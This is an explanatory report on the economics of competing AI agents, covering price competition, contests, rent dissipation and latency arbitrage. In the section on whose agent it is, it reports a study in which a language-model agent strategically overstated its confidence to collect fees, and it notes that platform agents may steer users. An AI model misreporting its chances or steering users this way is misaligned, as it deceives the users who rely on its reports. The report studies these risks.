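# How competition between automated agents can erode the gains of the people they affect

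## What does it mean for competing agents to erode people's gains?

An agent is a software system that acts for a person or organisation, its principal, in a market, a negotiation or an official procedure. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the words in nearly the same way in *The Coasean Singularity?*, and count both shoppers and the firms that sell to them as principals. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the examples of ChatGPT's agent mode and Amazon's Rufus, which already search and compare products for shoppers. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

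People adopt agents because they expect a better deal or less work, and their rivals and trading partners adopt them for the same reason. When these agents interact, the outcome depends on the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone in it. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting agents can be rational for every consumer and firm while the resulting equilibrium is worse than it could have been. When competition between agents lowers what the affected people gain, measured against a stated baseline, this report calls the fall erosion. Competition between agents can also raise what people gain, so the same method must be able to measure increases.

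### One sale and four ways to lose from it

Suppose a buyer values a good at $100 and the seller can supply it for $60. A sale makes them $40 better off in total, and this gain is called the surplus. The price determines how they divide it. At a price of $80, the buyer gains $20, which is the consumer surplus, and the seller gains the other $20.

Now let agents into the sale. The buyer can lose in four ways.

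| What happens | Price | Buyer keeps | Seller keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Transferred: the price rises | $95 | $5 | $35 | $40 |
| Spent: each side pays $15 for an agent | $80 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Lost: no deal | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Misdirected: the agent buys the wrong thing | $80 | −$10 | $20 | $10 |

A transfer is the simplest case. The seller's agent bargains better than the buyer does, the price goes to $95, and $15 moves from the buyer to the seller. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real goods. For a week, agents built on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price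 in the market was $12. Transfers can also come from how sellers' agents respond to each other. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Language-model agents that read the raw price history and posted a new price each period could hold prices well above cost. When agents worked from summaries and updated their pricing only occasionally, their prices drifted towards cost if they faced copies of themselves.

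Spending is different because the price may not change. If each side pays $15 for an agent and the two agents offset each other's efforts, the parties end up at the old price with $15 less each. The part of that $30 that pays for computing and electricity is used up, while any part that is profit for the agents' suppliers is a transfer to a third party. The buyer and the seller lose the same amount in either case.

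A lost deal wipes out the whole $40, but a gain can also shrink while the parties negotiate. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents over a supply contract. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Because waiting carried a cost, the delay used up 21–34% of the largest possible surplus. That cost was an assumption of the experiment, which Liang and Xu describe as a stress test.

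In the misdirected case, the agent pays $80 for something worth only $70 to its principal. If the wrong item also costs the seller $60, the seller still makes $20, but the buyer loses $10. *Project Deal* had a small example of this, in which one participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Misdirection is more troubling when someone steers the agent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) measures consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Average surplus fell 37%, from 0.303 with fair rankings to 0.191 when the platform distorted its rankings and sellers exploited the agent's biases. Sellers could not do this without the platform's help.

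The table's last column separates losses that someone else collects from losses that nobody collects. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, writes this out for a simulated market in which a language model buys subscriptions. Add the buyer's gain to the sellers' profits and every payment cancels, because one side's expense is the other side's income. What remains is

total surplus = buyer's value − seller's cost − cost of computing − cost of the sellers' price descriptions.

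The total gain does not depend on the price, so a rise from $80 to $95 hurts the buyer without changing the total. Spending, failed deals and wrong purchases all reduce the total. One side can bear the entire reduction, as in the snowboard example.

When there are many buyers, a higher price reduces the total surplus because some people stop buying. Someone who values the good at $90 would buy it at $80 but not at $95, so the higher price eliminates the $30 surplus from that sale. For the people who still buy, the price increase is purely a transfer.

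### Compared with what?

Whether the buyer has lost anything depends on the comparison. Suppose that an agent facing an unassisted person can move the price by $18 in its principal's favour, that two agents cancel out, and that each agent costs $15. After paying for the agents, the two sides keep:

| | Seller has no agent | Seller has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has no agent** | buyer $20, seller $20 | buyer $2, seller $23 |
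| **Buyer has an agent** | buyer $23, seller $2 | buyer $5, seller $5 |

The buyer is $3 better off with an agent whatever the seller does, getting $23 instead of $20 if the seller has no agent, and $5 instead of $2 if the seller has one. The same is true for the seller, so both buy agents, and this is the only equilibrium. The buyer then gets $3 more than if only the seller had an agent, and an advertisement for the agent could honestly quote that gain. But the buyer is $15 worse off than in the no-agent baseline, which is the outcome for the same people if nobody used an agent.

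Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured a gap of this kind for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real payments at stake. When everyone else stayed on the platform, active users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would on average have paid $24 and $6 to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own. Being off the platform was worse when other students were still on it. Map apps were also valued less in the collective version of the questions, but their value stayed clearly positive, so the method does not classify every product as a trap. The students had volunteered for a study about deactivating their accounts, which makes the exact amounts less certain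 for users in general. For agents, the results show that asking people what they would lose by giving up their own can produce a large positive answer even when the market as a whole makes them worse off.

Researchers can use a baseline in which everyone has an equally good agent to measure inequality. In *Project Deal*, people with the weaker model did worse than they would have done with the stronger one. It is unknown whether they did worse than they would have done with no agents at all, because every run of the market used agents. Many of the 186 deals in the run that counted might never have happened without agents, and 46% of the participants asked said they would pay for such a service. Researchers also can't simply ask people whether they lost out, because participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

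The no-agent baseline can also change. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares a platform's shopping agent with consumers who choose for themselves and whose attention is distorted by how products are displayed. In one part of the model, a stronger distortion lowers prices for these unassisted consumers. The agent's measured advantage then shrinks because the alternative has improved, even though the agent's own prices and purchases are unchanged. The agent can produce gains or losses in the model, and sometimes both, as when total consumer surplus rises but some of the people who switch products lose.

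How much a buying agent helps consumers also depends on whether sellers have had time to respond. In Ning's simulation, two sellers each chose a markup and one of three ways of describing their fees, from plain to convoluted. A buying agent with a calculator picked a best offer 84% of the time, and one given a verified total price did so 69% of the time. With the sellers' choices held fixed and weighted equally, the calculator left consumers better off. When the sellers could choose whatever earned them the most, the ranking reversed in the worst equilibrium for consumers, where their surplus was 53.06 units with verified totals and 32.92 with the calculator. A few mistakes at the prices most profitable to sellers can hurt consumers more than many mistakes elsewhere. The reversal is fragile, since the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 when Ning resampled the scenarios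 and solved the game again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a more accurate agent can leave consumers worse off than that verified totals are the better tool.

### Why competition is supposed to work

The expectation that competition serves people has a precise form in economics, the first welfare theorem. It is the result that, under certain conditions, a competitive equilibrium leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. The conditions are demanding:

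- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is large enough to move them.
- Everything people care about has a market and a price, so nobody imposes a cost on a bystander without paying for it.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- People choose what they like best among the things they can afford, and would always like a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose a different allocation would be better for one person and worse for nobody. The person who gains could not have afforded their new bundle at the market's prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have spent the difference on something they preferred. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the old one. But producers were already making the most valuable output they could at those prices, so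 the economy cannot supply it.

In the example, the sales at $80 and $95 are both Pareto efficient, since any change in price that helps one party hurts the other. So even if all its conditions held, the theorem would rule out waste but not a transfer at the buyer's expense.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the welfare theorems as the benchmark for its survey of how agents may affect markets. Agents that search and check prices with little effort should bring markets closer to the conditions the theorems assume. But the theorems also assume that people choose what they like best, and an agent choosing for someone can fail to do this because nobody can spell out all their preferences in advance. The agent can then make the wrong purchase at a given price, and prices can come to reflect agents' errors instead of what people want.

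According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent of each other and average out to zero. If ten thousand agents each misjudge a toaster at random, the overestimates offset the underestimates and the price hardly moves, although some of the people they shop for still get the wrong toaster. If the agents share a bias towards one brand, or a third party manipulates them all into favouring it, demand for that brand rises and its price may rise too, including for people who do their own shopping. Shared errors are a realistic worry when many agents are copies of the same model.

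Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy with artificial delegates and shows that, at given prices, the principal's loss from a wrong purchase is at most twice the largest gap between the agent's valuation of an option and the principal's own. The factor of two arises because the agent can overrate the bad option and underrate the good one at the same time. In the example, the right purchase leaves the buyer $20 ahead and the wrong one $10 behind, a loss of $30, so the agent must have misjudged at least one of the two by $15 or more. The result is reassuring for agents that are nearly right, but it takes prices as fixed, and competition between agents may change them.

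Agents may also break other conditions. Sellers' pricing software can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, so sellers no longer take prices as given. When applying for jobs takes little effort, applications can flood employers, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that no applicant bears the burden this creates. Hadfield and Koh fear a "race to the bottom" in bargaining, in which principals choose ever tougher agents and destroy the surplus they are bargaining over. An earlier version of their chapter also describes a model in which self-copying machines drive human consumption to zero.

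Violating one of the theorem's conditions does not prove harm. The conditions are sufficient for efficiency, but real markets never met them, so a new violation can offset an old one. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower sellers' prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for the agents' mistakes. An agent that acts for one side also doesn't have to harm the other. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who delegated their decisions to an agent improved their counterparts' outcomes, and probably their own.

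Competing agents erode a group's gains if the group keeps less once agents compete and everyone has adjusted to them than it did in the baseline. What the group keeps is the total value to its members of what they obtain, minus what they pay for it and what they spend on agents. A failed deal adds no value, but its costs still count. In an official procedure, a permit or a benefit takes the place of the good, and fees and waiting take the place of the price. The question is under what conditions the group keeps less, how much less, and whether the difference has been transferred, spent, lost or misdirected.

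## When does competition between agents leave people better off?

The optimistic case begins with shoppers who don't compare prices. Suppose two shops sell the same good, which costs them $60 a unit to supply, and 400 people might buy one. The most each person would pay ranges evenly from $60 to $100. Half of them visit each shop, and nobody has time to check the other. Each shop's profit is then highest at $80, when 100 of its 200 visitors buy and it makes $2,000. At $79, it would gain five buyers but make only $1,995.

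Once everyone has a free agent that checks both shops, a shop that cuts its price to $79 wins all the customers, sells to 210 people and earns $3,990. The other shop sells nothing until it responds, and at $78 it wins everyone back and earns $3,960. The shops can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to their cost of $60. They stop there because a shop that charged less would lose money on every sale, and a shop that charged more would sell nothing. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

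| | Both shops charge $80 | Both shops charge $60 |
|---|---|---|
| People who buy | 200 | 400 |
| Buyers keep | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Shops keep | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total | $6,000 | $8,000 |

The buyers gain $6,000. Of this, $4,000 is a transfer from the shops, and the other $2,000 goes to 200 people who would not pay $80 for the good but value it at more than it costs to supply. Buyers keep the whole gain because a shop that raised its price to take some of it back would lose its customers.

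People without agents can gain too. If only half of the 400 people use agents, a shop gains by undercutting until the price reaches about $64. Below that, it earns more by going back to $80 and selling to the visitors who don't compare prices. In equilibrium the shops vary their prices unpredictably between about $64 and $80, so nobody pays more than before, and the shops' profits fall by half.

Many economists expected the internet to lower prices by making search easier, and it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that searching still took people's time, which becomes more valuable as they become more productive. Agents search using computing instead, so the prediction may hold this time. But Shahidi and colleagues also point out that easier search can raise prices when products differ. If agents find each person the product that suits them best, buyers have less reason to go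 elsewhere, and sellers can charge them more.

### Savings beyond search

Besides searching, people who use a market have to negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these transaction costs help determine how people organise economic activity, and Shahidi and colleagues build their case for agents on his idea. If agents can do this work at very low cost, people can make exchanges that were previously not worth the trouble.

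The savings could be largest for people who face more experienced counterparts. Someone who buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who sell houses every day, and an agent that draws on millions of transactions could narrow that gap in experience. Phone companies profit from customers who choose the wrong contract for their usage, and an agent that picked the right one would end that profit. An agent could also start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead, with many landlords at once. As agents direct more money towards products that suit people, firms have more reason to improve their products and less to spend on persuasion.

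Agents could also make better market rules practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a matching procedure called deferred acceptance. In a job market, applicants apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until there are no applications left to make. At that point, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches, and applicants cannot gain by misstating their preferences. Most matching platforms use simpler methods because few people want to rank hundreds of options, but an agent that knew its user's tastes could produce the ranking.

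In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the effort of communicating. A person may stay with an expensive tax preparer because switching would mean explaining their finances again. If the person had an assistant agent and each preparer had a service agent, the assistant could explain the finances and ask for several offers. Platforms such as Amazon and OpenTable charge fees partly because they make it easy for customers and businesses to find and deal with each other. Agents that could do this directly would weaken the platforms' position, although people might still want a platform to vet sellers and settle disputes.

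These arguments are about what agents make possible. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, partly because messages that take little effort to send can also overwhelm the people who receive them. A later section discusses this problem.

### How biased agents can lower prices

A less accurate agent can sometimes leave buyers better off. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2025) looks for the recommendation rule that is best for a buyer when the seller knows the rule and sets its price accordingly. Recommending a product whenever it is worth more to the buyer than it costs is best for the buyer at any given price, but it gives the seller little reason to lower the price.

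In their example, scaled here to dollars, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and so is the seller's cost, which only the seller knows. The best rule for the buyer is to recommend the product if

(100 + value) / 4 ≥ price.

The left side never exceeds $50, so a seller who charges more than that gets no recommendations. For a seller whose cost is $20, the two rules work out as follows:

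| | Accurate rule | Buyer's best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's price | $60 | $35 |
| Chance of a sale | 40% | 60% |
| Buyer's expected gain | $8 | $21 |
| Seller's expected profit | $16 | $9 |

The buyer gives up some good deals, since at $35 the agent doesn't recommend the product to people who value it at $38. At prices below about $33, it recommends some products that are worth less than they cost, which rewards sellers with extra sales for charging low prices. Sellers whose costs exceed $50 sell nothing. Averaged over all possible costs, the buyer's expected gain doubles from $4.17 to $8.33, entirely at the sellers' expense.

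It is difficult for the agent to commit to rejecting high prices. Once a seller has posted a price of $60, an agent that wants to help a user who values the product at $90 should recommend it. If sellers expect the agent to do so, they will keep charging $60. The agent can block the sale because the buyer in the model can't find the product without a recommendation. A rule designed for sellers would use the same power to leave the buyer with no gain. Better information doesn't necessarily help the buyer either. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption* (2023), the first version of the paper, found that a more precise algorithm can raise prices.

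Mistaken purchases can lower prices as well. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies targeted advertising that makes people willing to pay more than a product is worth to them. Suppose the product is worth between $0 and $100 to each of 100 people, with their values spread evenly, and costs nothing to supply. A monopolist would charge $50 and earn $2,500. At $27, it would sell to 73 people and earn only $1,971. But if manipulation led another 20 people to buy at $27, the monopolist would earn $2,511, so it would lower its price.

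The 50 original buyers would then save $23 each, and 23 people who had found the product too expensive would gain by buying it. The 20 manipulated buyers would lose an average of about $10. Consumers as a group would have a net gain of about $1,200. Hadfield and Koh apply this result to shopping agents.

But the errors lower the price only if they add buyers at the low price and not at higher ones. Otherwise, the seller has no reason to cut it. In Dai and Koh's example, manipulation designed to benefit consumers lowers the price from $50 to about $27, while manipulation designed to benefit the seller raises it to about $82. They also find that someone who wants to help consumers can do just as well by controlling what people learn about the product, without manipulating anyone. So the model is a reason not to treat every mistake by an agent as a loss to consumers as a whole, but it is a weak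 argument for tolerating mistakes.

### How an accurate agent can leave people worse off

The model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* assumes the opposite, that the AI ranks products perfectly. Three firms sell products A, B and C, of high, middle and low quality. A platform displays two of them, and shoppers without AI consider only those two. Shoppers also give too little weight to either price or quality, whichever differs less strikingly between the products. The AI has access to all three products and to each shopper's willingness to pay for quality. As an assistant it shows the shopper the best two, and as an agent it picks the best one. Each firm sets a single price for everyone.

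If the platform displays A and C, the assistant adds B, a closer rival to both, and the prices of A and C fall. If the platform displays A and B, their prices can rise even though the assistant adds C as a competitor. The assistant shows B beside A to people who care a lot about quality, and beside C to people who care less. B would have to cut its price for everyone to win customers from C, so it may earn more by giving up those customers and charging the others more. A then faces less competition from B and raises its price too.

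Some shoppers can lose even when prices fall. Take a shopper who notices price more than quality and counts each dollar of quality as only 50 cents. The prices below are illustrative:

| Product | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $45 | $40 |
| B | $70 | not displayed | $20 |
| C | $20 | $8 | $6 |

Without AI, she compares A with C. A's extra $80 of quality feels like $40 to her, which is more than the $37 difference in price, so she buys A and gains $55. With AI, the assistant shows her A and B, which are the best two. A's extra $30 of quality feels like $15, but A costs $20 more, so she buys B and gains $50. A had become $5 cheaper and would have given her $60.

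An agent that chose A for her would prevent this mistake, but it can also weaken price competition. Shoppers who underrate quality force firms to compete on price. An agent gives quality its full weight, so a firm with a better product can charge more for it. When the platform displays A and B, both prices can rise, and total consumer surplus then falls. Consumers gain if C is a close enough substitute for B to limit the increase.

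The model assumes that production is free and that the platform and the firms can predict how shoppers will choose, so we can't use it to estimate how often these losses occur. In the model, the losses can occur even when the AI is unbiased and competent, because a good ranking can change what people compare and what sellers charge, and either change can outweigh the benefit of the ranking.

### What agents choose in a shop

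Real agents make mistakes of their own. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had language models choose from eight products at a time in a mock online shop. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. In a separate test where one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

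The undercutting argument depends on customers moving to the cheaper seller. In the mock shop, a 1% increase in a product's price made agents roughly 1.6% to 2.2% less likely to choose it, which is similar to estimates for human shoppers. If sales fall by 2% for each 1% increase in price, a seller earns the most by charging twice its cost. If agents shopped this way, prices would stay far above the $60 in the two-shop example. But the products differed, and the agents' instructions were to find a good product for a typical person, with no mention of price. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to it. Telling them to ignore position made little difference.

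Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, to appeal to the shopping agent. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. A seller that can win customers this way has less need to cut its price.

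The tested models date from 2025, and the newer ones generally made fewer outright errors, so current agents probably miss fewer bargains. The position effects are harder to predict, since one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. People also favour products near the top of a page. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they assist or replace, not with an ideal shopper. The mock shop had no human shoppers, so it can't show whether delegating to these agents would have made people better or worse off.

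### Whose agent is it?

So far we have assumed that the agent is trying to help its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users control and take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent is convenient and may work better because it has access to the platform's data. But it may also favour the products that earn the platform the most, and it can't easily take its user to a competing platform.

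Platforms can slow down or block outside agents. Rothschild warns that this could keep switching costs high and let platforms retain much of the surplus that agents create. A later section discusses whether users should have a legal right to bring their own agent.

A user's own agent can also have divided loyalties if its supplier earns money whenever the user relies on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who can do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an agent a smaller fee and risk failure. The agent collects the fee even if it fails. It knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence before she decides.

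Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then claim to be confident about a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues had a language model act as the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who takes these reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knows how the agent misreports still suffers about 71% of that loss, because the reports don't separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents are of the more capable type.

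The size of the loss depends on the fees and success rates in the game, and its users were simulated. But the incentive also changed the model's behaviour on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of success. The average confidence it reported exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when researchers just asked for it, and by 19 points when its reports affected whether the user would rely on it. Competition might help if users could easily compare agents' records, but rival agents that earn their fees in the same way would have the same reason to exaggerate.

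### When the gains reach people

People are most likely to gain from easier search when several independent sellers offer close substitutes. The sellers also have to compete, and pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement between them, as a later section explains. The agents must also be able to find the full price. This gives sellers a reason to obscure it, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to try.

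People are better off only if their agents cost less than they save. In the two-shop example, the gain averages $15 for each of the 400 people, so a charge of $15 per person would use up all of it. Software costs little to copy, which should keep agents cheap. But if more computing makes an agent perform better, people may spend more when the stakes are higher. Making agents free doesn't solve the problem if suppliers earn the money back by steering users.

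An agent's response to what sellers know about its user also matters. If a seller knows exactly how much each buyer would pay, and agents accept any price up to that amount, the seller can charge all of it and leave buyers with no gain. Ichihashi and Smolin show that when agents follow the best rule for buyers, the seller's knowledge doesn't change buyers' average gain, but shifts some of it from people who value the product highly to people who value it less. To protect its user from a well-informed seller, an agent must therefore be prepared to refuse some prices that the user would accept.

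Finally, undercutting works because the shops can supply everyone who wants to buy. When agents compete for a fixed number of jobs, flats or appointments, better searching can improve how they are matched to people, but it can't create more.

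## When do agents spend the gain on winning it?

When several people want the same flat or contract, each person's agent can improve that person's chances by replying faster, preparing a stronger offer or arguing for longer. This effort takes computing and money, which people spend whether they win or lose. Economists call this a contest. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it. If it is 90%, people competing for something worth $100 spend a total of $90.

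### Why cheaper effort saves nothing

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of a contest in 1980. Sorokin and Matros recall in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) that he meant it to cover court trials and any other conflict between two parties. In the model, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort.

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. A contestant who puts in x units, while the others put in Y units in total, expects to gain

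V × x / (x + Y) − c × x.

More effort pays as long as it adds more to the expected winnings than it costs. The contestant therefore stops where

V × Y / (x + Y)² = c.

In equilibrium, equal rivals make equal efforts, so Y is (n − 1)x and total effort is nx. Putting these into the condition gives each rival's effort:

x = V(n − 1) / (n²c).

*Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026) derives the same formula for traders who compete for the same arbitrage profits. To get total spending, multiply each rival's effort by its cost c and by the number of rivals n:

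total spending = V(n − 1) / n.

In this model, lowering the cost of effort doesn't change how much rivals spend in total. With a $100 prize and effort at $1 a unit, two rivals put in 25 units each and spend $50 between them. If agents reduce the cost to 25 cents a unit, each rival puts in 100 units and they still spend $50. Ten rivals spend $90 between them, and each expects to come out only $1 ahead.

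Agents can also reduce the time it takes to enter a contest, but this saving can disappear too. Suppose ten people could compete for the $100, but entering takes $20 worth of each person's time. Two will enter, because a third would expect to lose money. They spend $50 on the contest and $40 on entering, which leaves $10 between them. If agents make entry free, all ten enter and spend $90 on the contest, so the group still keeps only $10.

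### The adoption dilemma

So far, everyone has had the same costs. Now suppose only one of two rivals has an agent, and it reduces her cost of effort to a quarter of his. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for contests between unequal rivals. In this case, each rival spends $16, but her $16 buys four times as much effort, so she wins 80% of the time. She nets $64 on average ($80 − $16), and he nets $4 ($20 − $16).

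If he gets the same agent, they are equal again and each nets $25, minus the price of the agent. One rival's results are:

| | Other rival has no agent | Other rival has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No agent** | $25 | $4 |
| **Agent** | $64 − price | $25 − price |

Buying an agent raises the buyer's result from $25 to $64 if the rival has none, so it is worth up to $39. If the rival already has one, buying raises the result from $4 to $25, so it is worth up to $21. Both therefore buy at any price below $21. At a price of $20, each ends up with $5 instead of the $25 they would have had if neither had bought one.

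If agents cost between $21 and $39, only one of the two rivals buys. The buyer gains, but less than the other rival loses. Above $39, neither buys. So the two rivals do not gain as a group from being able to buy agents at any price above zero.

More powerful agents make the dilemma worse. If an agent cut the cost of effort to a tenth, a rival without an agent would net 83 cents against a rival who had one. Both would then buy an agent at any price up to about $24, which is nearly everything they would have kept without agents.

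A supplier with no competitors could charge each rival just under $21 for the original agent and collect almost $42, most of it profit if the software cost little to run. If suppliers competed and the price fell close to zero, each rival would again end up with about $25. So in this model, two equal rivals who both adopt agents lose only what they pay for them. They can lose more if agents also change how quickly the cost of effort rises.

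### When the prize survives

A person who writes proposals by hand gets tired, so the tenth takes more out of them than the first. Suppose the cost of effort rises with its γth power. If γ is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, give the share of the prize that equal rivals then spend in a Tullock contest:

rent dissipation = (1/γ) × (n − 1) / n.

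When γ is 2, two rivals together spend $25 of a $100 prize, and ten spend $45. The total never exceeds $50, however many rivals there are, because each one stops when further effort becomes too expensive.

Software doesn't get tired, and its thousandth proposal may cost about as much as its first. If agents lower γ from 2 to 1, two rivals' combined spending rises from $25 to $50, and each nets $25 instead of $37.50. This loss occurs even if the agents are free to use. In the model, cheaper effort alone doesn't change what people spend, but removing the limits set by fatigue increases it.

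Making effort harder does not protect people who use it to show that they are the best candidate, as they might for a promotion. In Frankel and Kartik's model, strong candidates have to do more than weaker ones would be willing to copy. If the effort becomes harder for everyone, they all do less of it but bear the same burden. Having fewer rivals or more prizes reduces the waste. With equal candidates and a fixed number of prizes, the total spent on competing approaches the full value of the prizes as the field grows. The next section discusses job applications, where agents can also make such signals less informative.

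Discouragement also limits spending. When only one rival had an agent, the two spent $32 in total instead of $50, because the rival without an agent had little hope of winning and the one with an agent didn't need to try as hard. Deng and colleagues study this effect in contests made up of several battles.

In a best-of-three contest for $100, with each battle decided by Tullock's lottery, the two rivals together spend about $33 on the first battle. The winner then needs one more victory, while the loser needs two, and their combined spending falls to about $19 on the second battle. The leader wins it 75% of the time. If the leader loses, the rivals together spend $50 on the third battle. The expected total is $64, which is more than the $50 they would spend on a single battle but well below the value of the prize.

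Deng and colleagues prove that rivals in a best-of-K contest never spend the full value of the prize, however long the contest, because an early lead keeps its value. But if the winner has to win many battles in a row, one defeat wipes out a lead, so neither side gives up and together they spend almost the full value of the prize. The same thing happens in their model when a changing environment keeps overturning the leader's position, which they suggest is how firms compete over emerging technologies. Rivals whose agents overtake each other with every new model may be in a similar position, and their spending could stay high.

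Limits on effort can also protect the prize. If two rivals compete for $100 and each may put in at most 10 units of effort at $1 a unit, they spend $20 in total and keep $80. If effort costs 25 cents a unit instead, they spend $5 and keep $95, because neither can use the saving to buy more effort. The limit has to cover everything that affects who wins, or rivals will put their effort into whatever it leaves out.

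Some of the effort may also be useful to other people. If two builders competing for a $100 prize each spend $25 improving their designs for the same client, they use up half of the prize. But if the improvements are worth $30 to the client, only $20 of the spending is lost. In the previous section's example of price competition, the shops that undercut each other gave up all their profit to their customers. Rent dissipation therefore measures what contestants give up, which can be much more than the total loss to everyone.

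One contestant's effort can make a rival's effort less or more effective. In Tullock's model, extra effort by the contestant who is ahead makes the other's effort less effective, which Sorokin and Matros call suppression. They point out that research can do the opposite when patents are weak, because a leading firm's discoveries spread and make its rival's research more productive. In their model, which allows both effects, spending is highest when suppression is moderate. The formula V(n − 1)/n is therefore a useful starting point, but how much contestants spend depends on how effort affects the outcome.

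### The race to trade first

Financial trading is the best-measured example of such a contest between automated agents. Suppose a trading firm's software offers to sell a share for £10.01. The price of a related contract then jumps, showing everyone watching that the share is now worth £10.05. The firm's software tries to cancel the offer, while other firms' software tries to buy at the old price. If another firm's order arrives before the cancellation, that firm gains 4p a share at the first firm's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

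In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim traced the problem to the design of exchanges. An exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and uses the same technology, one message arrives first, and its sender gets the profit. Firms therefore have a reason to keep paying for more speed. They have built microwave links between cities and put their computers next to the exchanges' computers, and over about a decade the race went from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

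Aldridge (2026) describes this as an adoption dilemma in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. A firm that invests in speed can snipe a rival that doesn't, but if both invest, both pay and neither has an advantage. People who invest in the market pay too, because firms that post offers cover their expected losses by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices.

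For a long time, nobody knew how much was at stake in these races, because ordinary market data show the order that succeeded but not the ones that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) addressed this problem by using the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained. The record covered the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer for the same share at the same price and at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

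| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Typical gap between the winner and the next contestant | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | about 22% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Annual total in the UK | about £60 million |
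| Annual total in the world's stock markets | about $5 billion |

These profits amount to a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households need not worry about this tax when planning their savings. But they also estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the trading costs investors pay through the spread by 17%, which matters to a large fund.

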